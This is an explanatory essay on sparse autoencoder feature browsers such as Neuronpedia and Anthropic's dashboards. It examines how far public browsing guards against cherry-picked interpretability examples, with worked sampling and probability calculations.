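# Interactive feature browsers as a check on cherry-picked interpretability examples

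## Features, feature browsers and cherry-picking

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns an input into an output. Many papers in the field claim that some small part of a network responds to a concept that people recognise, such as cats or Arabic script, and they usually support the claim with a handful of examples. A single analysis can yield thousands or millions of such parts, so the published examples are a selection, and a reader who has only the paper cannot know how closely the rest resemble them. Cherry-picking means showing cases chosen because they support a claim, so that they look typical when they are not. An author who picks the clearest case because it is easy to explain can give the same false impression without intending to deceive.

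A feature browser is a public web interface where readers can inspect the features that a paper left out and judge whether its printed examples were cherry-picked.

### From internal activity to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network turns every token into a long list of numbers, which are the network's internal activity at that point. In the simplest case, each position in the list is one neuron. Explaining the network neuron by neuron mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study of a very small language model at the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

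One proposed cause is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of neurons. A feature is such a direction, treated as one unit and often labelled with a concept. A feature can be hard to find by looking at individual neurons, as the Arabic-script feature in the Anthropic study shows. It involves 27 neurons to a noticeable degree, but when the researchers searched for neurons with Arabic among their twenty strongest examples, they found only one neuron, with one such example.

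To find the directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of a few active features out of many:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here x is the list of numbers for one token (512 of them in the Anthropic study), and b is a baseline that is the same for every token. Each d_i is the direction of feature i, also a list of 512 numbers, scaled to length one. The feature's activation, f_i(x), measures how strongly the feature responds to this token. (Many papers also call x "activations"; here the word always means f_i.) So x is roughly the baseline plus the sum of each feature's direction multiplied by its activation. Most activations are zero, so most terms in the sum are zero too. Near the end of a long DNA sequence, Bricken and colleagues found only one active feature, so the formula there reduces to the baseline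 plus a multiple of that feature's direction.

The autoencoder computes the activations as f_i(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)_i. It subtracts the baseline, takes a weighted sum of what remains, adds a constant for each feature and replaces any negative result with zero. The training objective penalises both the squared difference between x and its reconstruction and the total size of the activations. The second penalty pushes most activations to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion samples and produced sets of features, which they call dictionaries, with 512 to 131,072 entries. They studied a dictionary with 4,096 entries most closely.

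The formula contains directions and activations but no concepts. A label such as "Arabic script" is a hypothesis, added afterwards, about when f_i is above zero. The hypothesis can fail on specificity, which is how often the labelled concept is present when the feature is active, or on sensitivity, which is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. In the Anthropic study, Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% at activations above 5. The feature does less well on sensitivity, because it is not active on the common Arabic prefix "al-", where a different feature is active instead.

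Checking thousands of labels by hand takes too long, so researchers also compute an automated interpretability score. A language model receives only the label and predicts where the feature will be active in texts it has not seen. The score measures how well these predictions match the feature's actual activity.

### One dashboard, element by element

A dashboard is the page in a feature browser that shows a single feature. Neuronpedia, a free public website, has a dashboard for feature 11195 of an SAE trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The SAE has 16,384 features.

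The page has two labels, both written by language models. GPT-4o mini wrote "references to cats". Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a longer label, which adds that the references often come in general statements or in discussions of animals. A cat in a detective story would fit the short label better than the long one. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the usual method, which is to collect texts where the feature is active and ask a language model what they have in common. According to *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to these pages, the labelling model typically receives the top activating examples, the texts on which the feature is most active. Users can vote on a label or add their own.

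Those same examples fill most of a typical dashboard. Each is a short passage with the feature's active tokens coloured, more strongly where activation is higher. For the cat feature, Neuronpedia searched 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, about 4.7 million tokens, and gives a density (the share of tokens on which the feature is active) of 0.177%. If that figure refers to the same passages, the feature was active on some 8,400 tokens, and a page with thirty examples would show less than half a percent of them. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), five doctoral students who knew the method used a similar dashboard, and a common request was to see the whole text, since words outside the snippet can affect the activation inside it.

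An activation histogram shows where the top examples fall among all the tokens on which a feature is active. It groups these tokens by activation, with weak responses on the left and strong ones on the right, and the height of each bar gives the number of tokens. The top examples all come from the far right edge. For the Arabic feature, the histogram shows the fall from 98% to 25%.

Two lists of output tokens follow. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. The lists show the tokens whose logits the feature raises or lowers most. For feature 11195, the raised tokens are " cats" (1.94), " Cats" (1.90) and eight more, down to " feline" (1.47). The lowered tokens are closing brackets from program code, the surname Aguilera, the French word "près" and other unrelated tokens, none lowered by more than 0.73. The raised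 list adds evidence beyond the example texts because the SAE trains only on the activity inside the model, not on the feature's effect on the output, as Bricken and colleagues point out for their own setup. When the example texts and the raised tokens both concern cats, two partly independent observations agree. The calculation is close to exact only in a one-layer model like theirs, because later layers in a deeper model can change the effect.

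Anthropic's 2023 dashboards also show the effect of removing the feature, which is called ablation. The researchers run a text through the model, subtract the feature's contribution, complete the model's computation, and underline each token in one colour if its probability fell and in another if it rose. Removing the Arabic feature made Arabic tokens less likely and a full stop more likely. Ablation gives more direct evidence than the list of raised tokens because it measures a change in the model's predictions on a real text.

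Neuronpedia also offers a search over 50 million features and other directions. Readers can type a phrase to find features whose labels have a similar meaning. Because this search relies on labels, a search for "cats" misses features that respond to cats but are labelled wrongly, and it returns features mislabelled "cats". Readers can also enter a passage, which the site runs through a model to find the most active features, regardless of their labels. A separate button opens a random feature.

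### Four choices that can flatter a claim

Authors make at least four choices when they write up an autoencoder's features, and each can make a finding look better than it is. The examples that follow are invented.

Start with the choice of features. A paper reports an SAE with 10,000 features and prints six, among them one for tax law and one for wedding speeches. All six are exactly as described. Of the other 9,994, half respond to nothing that anyone can name. The reader comes away believing that the method produces clean features, which is a claim about the typical feature, and six hand-picked ones cannot support it. (Bricken and colleagues themselves warn that the features they study in detail are cherry-picked.)

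The choice of examples can make a single feature look more specific than it is. Suppose a feature is labelled "chess", and the ten texts that activate it most strongly are all commentaries on chess games. Lower in the activation histogram, where most of its active tokens lie, it also responds to restaurant bills ("check, please"), bank checks and checklists. Ranking examples by activation produces this effect even when nobody selects them by hand. Bricken and colleagues report that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when only the top examples are shown.

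The choice of prompt matters when the claim is about how a model reached an answer. The evidence is often an attribution graph for one prompt, a diagram of which features influenced which others and the output. For example, researchers might ask a model for the currency used where the Eiffel Tower stands and get a graph that runs from a "Paris" feature through "France" to "euro". If they tried twenty landmarks and fifteen of the graphs had no country in the middle, a paper that showed only the Eiffel Tower graph would hide the more common result.

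A feature's label can mislead even when every text shown is representative. For example, a feature might be active on "sorry", "we apologise" and "unfortunately", almost always in replies from customer service departments. "Apology" and "polite refusal in business letters" would both fit. If a paper labels the feature "guilt" instead, the label overstates what the examples show, and more examples of the same kind would not contradict it.

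A feature browser helps more with some of these four kinds of cherry-picking than with others. If every feature is published, readers can correct for the selection of features by opening others. They can correct for the selection of examples only if the dashboard includes weak activations as well as strong ones. A fixed set of pages does little about the selection of prompts, because readers need a tool that runs their own text. A flattering label can still influence sceptical readers, because it usually appears at the top of the page they open to check it.

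### From Microscope to Neuronpedia

The idea that readers should explore the evidence themselves is older than sparse autoencoders. The journal Distill opened in March 2017 to publish machine learning articles with interactive diagrams. In the launch-day announcement, *Distill*, Nielsen (2017) described the journal's ideal article as one that lets readers work directly with the models. Distill later published the Circuits articles, which analyzed a vision network neuron by neuron.

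OpenAI released Microscope in April 2020, partly to support that project. Microscope gave every neuron in the significant layers of eight well-known vision models (nine, according to one passage in the announcement) its own linkable page, and cut the time to inspect a neuron from minutes to seconds. Each page held synthetic images showing what the neuron responds to and, as InfoQ (2020) reported, real images that strongly activated it. The pages were still organized by neuron, and a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things (polysemanticity).

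Distill stopped publishing in July 2021. Its editors reported burnout among volunteers, who had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles (Distill, 2021). They said the main obstacle to having more interactive articles was the effort of making them, and they expected most such work to move to authors' own websites.

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023 with a browser for all the features in 90 dictionaries and a second view that lists every feature active on each token of 25 texts. The researchers included Chris Olah, who had contributed to Microscope and helped to draft the closing notice, and Shan Carter, one of Microscope's main developers. Kerrigan and colleagues say the browser was, to their knowledge, the first tool for ranking and exploring SAE features, and they trace two later open-source dashboard programs to it.

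Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 Small, a small, old OpenAI model. Neuronpedia's own history describes an early experiment in which the public was asked to write the explanations. The site then turned to SAE features and became a shared host for other people's research. Lin made the code open source in March 2025. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced attribution graphs that visitors can explore on the site.

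By autumn 2026 Neuronpedia held more than five terabytes of data, including SAEs from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, academic groups and individual researchers. The site now covers more than features. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists over 36,000 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) in June 2026 and a return to single neurons in November, with 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from the community. Anthropic helps fund the site and is a source of the research on it. The site's models range from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek V4 Flash and include no version of Claude or Gemini.

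## The argument that open browsing guards against selective examples

Publishing a browser does not change the examples in the paper. Most people will still see only the features that the authors chose. The argument for browsers concerns what happens afterwards: someone finds the cases that the authors left out, and authors who expect this choose more fairly in the first place. Written out, it has five steps:

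1. The browser contains the unflattering cases.
2. Some reader opens them.
3. That reader recognises that they do not fit the paper's claim.
4. The reader publishes the finding where other people will see it.
5. Authors expect this and select less.

A browser could help readers detect a misleading claim after publication, but only if steps 1 to 4 all happen. It could also deter authors from making such a claim, as long as they believe those steps would happen.

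### Detection

The chance of detection is a product of four chances, each of which assumes that the previous step succeeded (the vertical bar means "given that"):

P(detected) = P(contained) × P(opened | contained) × P(recognised | opened) × P(published | recognised)

If these four probabilities were 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 (invented figures), their product would be 0.054, so about one misleading claim in nineteen would be exposed. Adding the missing features to the browser would raise 0.9 to 1, but the product would only rise to 0.06. Doubling the chance that a reader publishes would double the product to 0.108. Authors have the most control over what the browser contains, but in this example improving that helps the least.

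A visitor to a feature browser can see evidence against a paper's claim and still not question the claim. Suppose the invented paper that printed six of its 10,000 features calls its features clean. A visitor to its browser opens a seventh, which is active on street addresses, the word "north" and closing brackets. She may decide that the feature has something to do with the formatting of locations and see nothing wrong. Or she may see that it has no clear meaning, reason that every method produces some bad features, and close the tab.

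Researchers in a neighbouring field have studied how well an outsider can detect selection. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for a model to reach another decision, for example that a rejected loan applicant would have succeeded with a higher income. Many explanations can be valid for the same decision, so a lender can choose among them. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation cherry-picked if another valid one ranks higher under the provider's true ranking rule. In their worked example, a rejected woman has five valid explanations. Under the rule "change as few things as possible", the best one changes her income and her gender. A lender who wants to hide the role of gender can look at all five and then announce a different, equally defensible rule that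 measures distance after rescaling the numbers. Under that rule, an explanation that leaves gender unchanged comes first, with a distance of 1.025 against 1.044. An auditor who sees all five explanations and the announced rule finds nothing wrong.

Hinns and colleagues conclude that even an auditor with full access to the procedure has an extremely limited ability to detect manipulation in practice, and they would rather constrain the procedure in advance than look for manipulation afterwards. This applies only partly to feature browsers. If a paper gives no rule for choosing its examples, a reader with access to every feature cannot show that the authors broke one. But someone using a browser often has an easier task than the auditor, because she can check the paper's claims without proving that the examples were cherry-picked. If a paper claims that most features are clean and a fair sample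 shows that most are not, the claim is false however the authors picked their examples.

### Deterrence

An author who selects flattering examples gains something, such as a more striking paper, but stands to lose reputation if someone exposes the selection. If G is the gain, L is the loss, and q is the author's own estimate of the chance of exposure, the selection stops being worthwhile when q × L is larger than G. That estimate need not match the true chance of detection. Authors who expect hundreds of sceptics to check their features may behave well even if nobody visits the page, and a careful reader they don't know about will not change the habits of authors who are sure that nobody looks.

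This reasoning only fits authors who know they are selecting. Someone who sincerely believes the top activating examples are typical doesn't see any advantage in showing only those, or any risk of being caught. Knowing that the public can inspect the features might still push such an author to look at the weaker activations before publishing, but then the benefit comes from the author's own checking.

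Deterrence is also hard to observe, because readers find no misleading claims whether it works or nobody opens the browser. The absence of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a paper is sound, and the lower the chance of detection, the weaker it is. A reader might think a claim is 30% likely to be misleading, then learn that nobody has objected to it. If readers catch 5.4% of misleading claims and never object to sound ones, she should lower her estimate to about 29%. If they catch half, she should lower it to about 18%.

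### Existence claims and claims about the typical feature

Selecting examples weakens some claims much more than others. "This SAE has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge" is an existence claim, so one sound example proves it, no matter how the authors found it or how many useless features the SAE also has. "The features of this SAE are interpretable" is a claim about the typical feature, and hand-picked examples, like the six in the invented paper, cannot support it.

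In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) distinguish showing that interpretable features exist from showing that features are generally interpretable. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. They describe four features in detail, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure, and write that these are meant only to show that interpretable features exist, not to represent the rest. They chose features with straightforward interpretations because automated analysis is more reliable on those. They also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and the features had significantly better automated interpretability scores on average. The comparison is fair, but it does not by itself establish that most features are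 interpretable, since neurons are hard to interpret.

Existence claims are useful, and they can be established without random sampling, as the existence of cells was. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn cite the discovery of cells as an example of how young sciences often begin with qualitative findings. That discovery led only much later to counting white blood cells in cancer research.

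Still, a claim that a feature exists needs a sound example, and selection can produce a misleading one. Among 34 million features, some will match a concept on a handful of texts by accident, so researchers have to test the feature they pick on text they didn't use to find it. Templeton and colleagues tested the bridge feature on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and it was the most active feature on average in every one. They also forced the feature to ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The feature's name is more open to dispute than its existence. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside reader objects that the feature is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Readers can easily check this because each feature's number in Templeton and colleagues'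 paper links to a random sample of its activations.

Readers therefore need to use a browser differently for the two kinds of claim. To check that a feature exists, they need to look closely at its page. To check a claim about the typical feature, they need a random sample and a definition of the population it is drawn from. About 65% of the 34 million features in the largest of the three SAEs were never active on a test sample of 10 million tokens, so a random sample from all of them would consist mostly of these dead features. Dead features don't affect the claim that a bridge feature exists, but a claim about "most features" can depend heavily on whether they are counted.

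### The rating in *Towards Monosemanticity*

Bricken and colleagues give the fullest version of the case for open browsing, because they admit to selecting their examples, report a measurement of their own and explain how to repeat it. They study four features in depth, for Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing computer files as letters and digits), and describe them as "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". These features are easier to analyze because a short program can estimate whether a string is, for example, Arabic or DNA from its characters alone. Nobody can easily write such a program for text about fantasy games, the subject of another feature. The researchers call this part of the paper an existence proof, and then ask how interpretable the rest of the features are.

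To find out, they had a single co-author, Adam Jermyn, score features and neurons. He worked blinded, which presumably means that he could not see whether an item was a feature or a neuron. They saw their earlier work's reliance on the strongest examples as a weakness, so they divided each item's range of activation into eleven equal intervals, sampled from across them, and had Jermyn score each interval separately against a single interpretation of the whole range. He gave up to 3 points for his confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the active tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the raised output tokens fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was, for a maximum of 14.

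Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature interval scored 12. The authors found, "very subjectively", that features were quite interpretable when they scored above 8.

The comparison with neurons is the more secure part of this result, because a lenient rater would have been lenient with neurons too, and the median neuron still scored 0. The absolute scores are less secure because Jermyn helped write the rubric, his team set the threshold of 8, and there was no second rater to compare him with. The median also gives little information about the worst cases, since nearly half of the intervals could have scored far below 12 without changing it. Before the scoring, the team removed 168 features that were never active on 100 million examples and 292 that were active on fewer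 than one in a million. This left 3,636 of the 4,096 features, and the rating covers under 5% of those 3,636.

The authors list some caveats to these experiments and add that, having inspected many features in the browser, they do not believe the caveats affect the results. Readers cannot check that inspection because it left no record, but they can examine the features themselves. The authors suggest sorting the browser by "random" to get an unbiased sample and doing one's own version of the rating. They also publish the neurons in the same format for comparison.

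The browser therefore lets readers add a second rater, rate a larger sample and look more closely at the low scores. A reader who followed the instructions and got a median of 5 would plainly contradict the published result. But she would have to supply most of the rigour herself. She would know that she was rating features, so to rate them blind she would need a colleague to shuffle them with neurons and hide which is which. The rating is also laborious, which is the reason Bricken and colleagues give for their small sample, and they are asking readers to do the same work as volunteers.

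Besides browsing, their invitation also includes a random draw, a rubric and a published number to compare with. A visitor who opens whatever looks interesting has none of these, so if she finds three strange features, she cannot tell whether that is many.

Authors can also draw the random sample themselves and print it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) has an appendix with dashboards for eight features drawn at random from those with middling sensitivity and high automated interpretability scores. It also includes all eight studied features that scored above 0.9 on interpretability but zero on sensitivity, which are among the least flattering examples of well-labeled features. Readers of the appendix see all these dashboards without visiting a website. However, they have to trust that the draw was random, and each dashboard shows only four of the fifteen activating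 texts. A browser would let them check the draw and read the other eleven texts.

### An April Fools' joke about dashboards

Showing a random sample or a full set of pages doesn't help a reader who can find a meaning in anything. People who worked with dashboards joked about this problem. On 1 April 2024, Callum McDougall, also a co-author of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, posted *A Selection of Randomly Selected SAE Features* on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. He and his co-authors had made up every feature in it. They promise to show that features which look uninterpretable at first often make sense after "further investigation / tweaking of dashboards", and that they have taken care not to fool themselves.

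One of their features has only four levels of activation. They read the levels, in order, as the slash, space, dot and dash of Morse code, and get "let me out of the box" over and over. Another feature is active on DNA. After widening the visible context twice, they conclude that it responds to the DNA of the brown rat, particularly Japanese variants. Near the end they present a feature for criticism of effective altruism, one for criticism of that criticism, and one for criticism of the criticism of the criticism. They then declare the whole subject unscientific.

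In the Morse example, the post's writers settle on the code after seeing the activations, and in the DNA example they keep changing the display until a pattern appears. A reader who does the same will not recognise a mismatch, because she has no prior interpretation for the evidence to contradict. One of the writers explained in a comment that they wanted to warn against "overly complicated stories" researchers can tell if they work too hard to explain their results, and added that the more realistic invented features were not far from real ones. The post is a joke by a few insiders and does not survey the field, but its writers also made real dashboards and ended the post by recommending Neuronpedia to anyone who wanted to explore features seriously. They evidently thought browsers were useful but easy to read too much into.

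### Why a browser can matter with few readers

Even if hardly anyone opens a given browser, one persistent reader can be enough to detect selective examples, and the browser makes that reader's objection much easier to settle. Without a browser, a critic has to train her own SAE, and the authors can reply that hers differs from theirs. If the paper has one, she can link to a page of the authors' own data, which anyone who doubts her can check. The evidence also stays available for as long as the site does, so a reader can return years later with a question nobody had thought of when the paper came out.

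The argument is strongest for models that outsiders cannot run themselves. Bricken and colleagues trained their small model on the Pile, a collection of text from outside the company, partly so that other people could reproduce the work. Claude 3 Sonnet was proprietary, and Templeton and colleagues did not disclose its size. Outside researchers could not train an SAE on its internal activity, so if Anthropic had published only the paper, they could not have examined any feature it omitted.

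Publishing every feature is also mild evidence that the printed examples are representative. Authors risk little by doing so if the unseen features resemble the printed ones, and more if they do not, so authors with something to hide have more reason to avoid it. Where publication is routine, a browser is only weak evidence, but readers have reason to ask why a paper lacks one.

A feature browser may help the authors and their colleagues before any outsider uses it. Bricken and colleagues thank people at Anthropic who helped them explore the features at what they call a "Feature Party". A team that prepares a page for every feature can look at the bad ones while it can still change the paper. If someone does, and the authors tone down a claim as a result, the browser has prevented a misleading claim, though people outside the team are unlikely to hear of it.

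## What is selected before the reader arrives

By the time a reader opens a feature's page, the authors have already chosen which part of the model to study, which texts to search for examples, which features to leave out, how to sample the examples and what would write the labels. Some of these choices make features look cleaner than they are, even when a program fills in every page and nobody hand-picks flattering cases.

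### From the model to a set of features

Templeton and colleagues trained all three of their SAEs at a single point halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet's layers, where they expected to find abstract features, so the browser has no page for anything the model represents only in earlier or later layers.

The SAEs also miss part of the activity at that point. Their reconstructions explained at least 65% of its variance, so up to about a third may lie outside the features. Bricken and colleagues measured the loss by its effect on predictions. When they replaced the activity of the layer they studied with the SAE's reconstruction, the small model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that this layer provides.

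Some of the missing features are for ordinary concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Chemical elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. A reader who searches for a borough and finds nothing learns that the SAE lacks a feature for it, but very little about the model, which may represent the borough through a combination of broader features. The paper gives the example of New York City, which features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify. In the abstract of a version dated May 2026, Templeton and colleagues call their set of features incomplete and say they lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether the features faithfully capture what the model computes.

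### The texts behind the examples

A feature's examples can only come from the texts that the researchers searched. Bricken and colleagues searched 100 million tokens of the small model's training data, taking ten tokens from each passage. Templeton and colleagues used two public collections, the Pile and Common Crawl, instead of Anthropic's internal data. They warn that these collections contain none of the conversations between a human and an assistant that Anthropic used in the final stage of Claude's training, so the pages may not show clearly what features do in such conversations.

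One feature is active on many prompts in the conversational format. In ordinary text, it appears to represent dialogue and the idea of an assistant. When the researchers set it to minus two times its maximum activation, Claude dropped its assistant persona and answered more like a person. They speculate that the feature plays an important part in that persona. A page of web text can show that the feature responds to dialogue, but not how it behaves in a conversation with Claude, which is how most people use the model.

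*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021), a study of an older language model from Google, was an early demonstration that examples can mislead in this way. A neuron's strongest examples could suggest one simple concept when the neuron was responding to something more complicated, and its strongest examples from another dataset could suggest a different concept. Weighted combinations of neurons, which is what features are, had the same problem. The researchers traced it partly to the narrowness of common text collections and recommended testing an interpretation on several datasets. Readers cannot do that in a browser whose examples all come from one dataset.

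The size of the sample also matters. A feature that is active on one token in a million should be active on about 100 tokens in Bricken and colleagues' sample, but on only about five of the 4.7 million tokens behind the Neuronpedia cat page. With so few cases, the strongest examples are all the examples, so a label based on them is a guess.

The length of each snippet is also chosen in advance. Bricken and colleagues show four tokens on either side of the chosen one. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* used ten on either side and checked whether each feature was still active when the model read only the shortened text. It kept the features that stayed active on at least 90% of their snippets. For Gemma 2 2B, this rule removed 51% of the features checked in an SAE with about 65,000 features, and 79% in one with about a million, probably because the shortened text lacked words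 that the activation depended on. So for a large share of features, a reader who has only short snippets is sometimes trying to explain an activation without seeing its cause.

### Features left out of the count

Bricken and colleagues left 460 dead and ultra-rare features, 11% of the dictionary, out of their analysis. These features are still in the browser, so a reader who draws at random will find some of them. The researchers report informally that almost none of the ultra-rare features are interpretable, and that the group appears to be an artefact of training the SAE. That is a fair reason to ignore them when studying the model, but a weaker one when making claims about what the method produces. As an invented example, if 90% of the remaining 3,636 features were interpretable and none of the excluded ones were, the share across the whole dictionary would be 80%.

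In other SAEs, such an exclusion could remove far more. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose replication appears as a comment in the same paper, trained an SAE on a different one-layer model. He found no dead features, but more than half were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these rare features detected the same direction, which he could not interpret, and on one input 95% of them were active at once. He reports that "a significant fraction" of the features in his SAE were interpretable, but the size of that fraction depends heavily on whether the rare features are included.

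The dead share can also grow with the size of the SAE. In the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, it rose from roughly 2% with 1 million features to 35% with 4 million and 65% with 34 million. The test sample was 10 million tokens, a tenth the size of Bricken and colleagues' sample. A feature that detects something real that comes up at random, on average once in 20 million tokens, has about a 61% chance of never being active in that sample. It would probably be counted as dead along with the features that do nothing.

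### Features withheld, and features without a known page

Templeton and colleagues did not link to at least one feature's page because of its examples, which they describe as "rather unpleasant". The feature is a general one for harm, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. When they gave Claude a request for instructions to make methamphetamine, with a reply that began "I", they estimated that this feature contributed more than any other to the next word being "cannot".

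The reason is understandable, but withholding the feature leaves readers unable to check something that provides much of the evidence about how Claude refuses a dangerous request. If many of the feature's weaker activations came from, say, news reports about hospitals, its description would need to change, and outsiders could not discover this from the browser. An appendix does list dozens of features for slurs, terrorism and weapons, under a warning that some examples include hateful content and descriptions of violence, so the paper did not withhold unpleasant text as a general policy. One entry, for harm and abuse including drugs and credit-card theft, closely resembles the withheld feature, though the paper does not identify the two as the same.

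The three SAEs have about 38.8 million features in total, of which about 15.5 million are not dead. Templeton and colleagues do not state how many of these have public pages or how they chose them. The paper links to pages for the features it discusses and to an interactive map where readers can explore the neighbours of particular features. Its list of contributions credits three people with scaling the visualisations to millions of features, but that does not mean Anthropic published that many.

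A reader can check the bridge feature despite the gap, but she cannot draw a new sample to check the comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons unless she knows what she is drawing from. If the public pages were mostly neighbours of features that the authors found interesting, even a random sample of those pages would be biased. The browser for *Towards Monosemanticity* avoids this problem because it is complete.

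### Ten examples from every level of strength

A program selects which of a feature's active tokens appear on its page. Anthropic's browsers show the strongest examples, along with random ones from equal intervals of activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* used the same interval sampling for its ratings. If the maximum activation is 11 and there are eleven intervals, the lowest covers activations between 0 and 1, the next covers 1 to 2, and so on.

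The Arabic-script feature shows why this is an improvement. A page of its strongest examples would look almost perfect, since 98% of the tokens with activations above 5 are Arabic. Where the feature is barely active, only 25% are Arabic, so most of the tokens on a page from that range would be wrong. That 25% is still about 190 times Arabic's share of the training data, so even weak activity is far from random. For most features, no program can count the right and wrong tokens, so a reader has to estimate the share of right tokens from the page.

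Interval sampling makes it easy to misestimate how often the labelled concept is present when a feature is active. Intervals of equal width in activation strength do not contain equal numbers of tokens, and the lowest interval often contains most of them. For example, a hypothetical feature might be active on 100,000 tokens. The lowest of 11 intervals contains 90,000 of them, and the concept is present in 20% of those. The ten higher intervals contain the other 10,000, and the concept is present in 95% of those.

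A page with ten examples from each interval has 110 examples. On average, 2 of the 10 in the lowest interval and 95 of the other 100 contain the concept:

(2 + 95) / 110 ≈ 88%

The true share comes from counting tokens:

(0.20 × 90,000 + 0.95 × 10,000) / 100,000 = 27,500 / 100,000 = 27.5%

So a reader who scrolls down the page sees a feature that is right about nine times in ten, when it is wrong nearly three times in four. The same feature looks different under each method of sampling:

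| Examples shown | Share that contain the concept |
|---|---|
| Only the higher intervals | 95% |
| Ten from each of 11 equal intervals | 88% |
| Ten from each tenth of the active tokens, ranked by strength | 27.5% |
| A random sample of all active tokens | 27.5% |

The third row uses deciles, which are groups with equal numbers of tokens instead of equal steps in strength. Nine of the ten deciles would come entirely from the lowest interval, so the examples on the page would look as mixed as the feature's activations are. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, by an outside reader, objects to the name of the Golden Gate Bridge feature over this same difference between the strongest activations and the typical one.

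This doesn't make interval sampling dishonest. A reader can recover the true share if the page also gives the number of tokens in each interval, as an activation histogram does, because she can then weight the intervals: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 95% = 27.5%. But ten examples are too few to estimate the share accurately in the lowest interval, which matters most because it holds 90% of the tokens. By chance she might see anywhere from zero to four correct examples there, which would put her estimate for the whole feature between about 10% and 46%.

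Equal weighting also affects the rating of 162 features and neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The median of 12 out of 14 is taken over intervals, so an interval with a few strong activations counts as much as one with thousands of weak ones. Bricken and colleagues report that the interpretations fit the stronger intervals better. A median weighted by the number of tokens in each interval could therefore be lower, though the paper does not report one.

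### Do strong activations matter more?

Anthropic's researchers reply that a count of tokens gives too much weight to activity that hardly affects the model. The reply is well founded for a one-layer model, because a feature's effect on the scores of the output tokens is roughly proportional to its activation. An activation of 8 moves those scores about eight times as far as an activation of 1. Bricken and colleagues therefore also weight the Arabic feature's active tokens by activation, and most of the total then comes from Arabic text.

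In the invented case, let the average activation be 0.05 in the lowest interval and 0.4 in the rest, where 1 is the maximum. Suppose too that, within each group, tokens with the concept are as strong on average as those without it. The weak tokens then contribute 90,000 × 0.05 = 4,500 units of activation and the strong ones 10,000 × 0.4 = 4,000. The share that falls on the concept is

(0.20 × 4,500 + 0.95 × 4,000) / 8,500 = 4,700 / 8,500 ≈ 55%

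Weighting by activation strength doubles the figure, but it is still far below the 88% on the page. Even if we accept the reply in full, nearly half of this feature's total activation is unrelated to its label.

The reply has less support for larger models. Bricken and colleagues say that their argument there depends on conjecture and rules of thumb, and is rigorous only for sufficiently small activations. Templeton and colleagues offer some support, since they have seen that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. But when they tested two prompts, the correlation between a feature's activation and the effect of removing it was only 0.12. For a prompt about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played, the California feature had one of the largest effects on the answer, although 96 other features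 were more strongly active. This measurement compares different features, so it does not refute the claim that any one feature matters more when it is more active, but it does show that a weak activation can be important.

How much the weak tokens matter also depends on what the feature is used for. An engineer using the invented feature as an alarm could ignore everything in the lowest interval, and the alarm would then be right 95% of the times it went off. But it would miss 18,000 of the 27,500 tokens where the concept is present and the feature is active, or about two thirds of them.

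### Labels made from selected examples

A label is a summary of whatever examples its writer received. For the invented feature, a writer who saw only the strongest examples would find the concept in 95% of them and name it with confidence. Bricken and colleagues gave their labelling model, Claude 2, a broader selection of 49 examples:

- ten from the strongest interval;
- two from each of twelve other intervals;
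- five chosen completely at random;
- ten in which the feature's strongest tokens appear in other contexts.

The last group helps with features such as one for the word "the" in texts on machine learning. Without examples of "the" in other texts, a labelling model could easily miss that the subject matters. Claude also received the output tokens that the feature raises and lowers most, and was told to keep its answer short.

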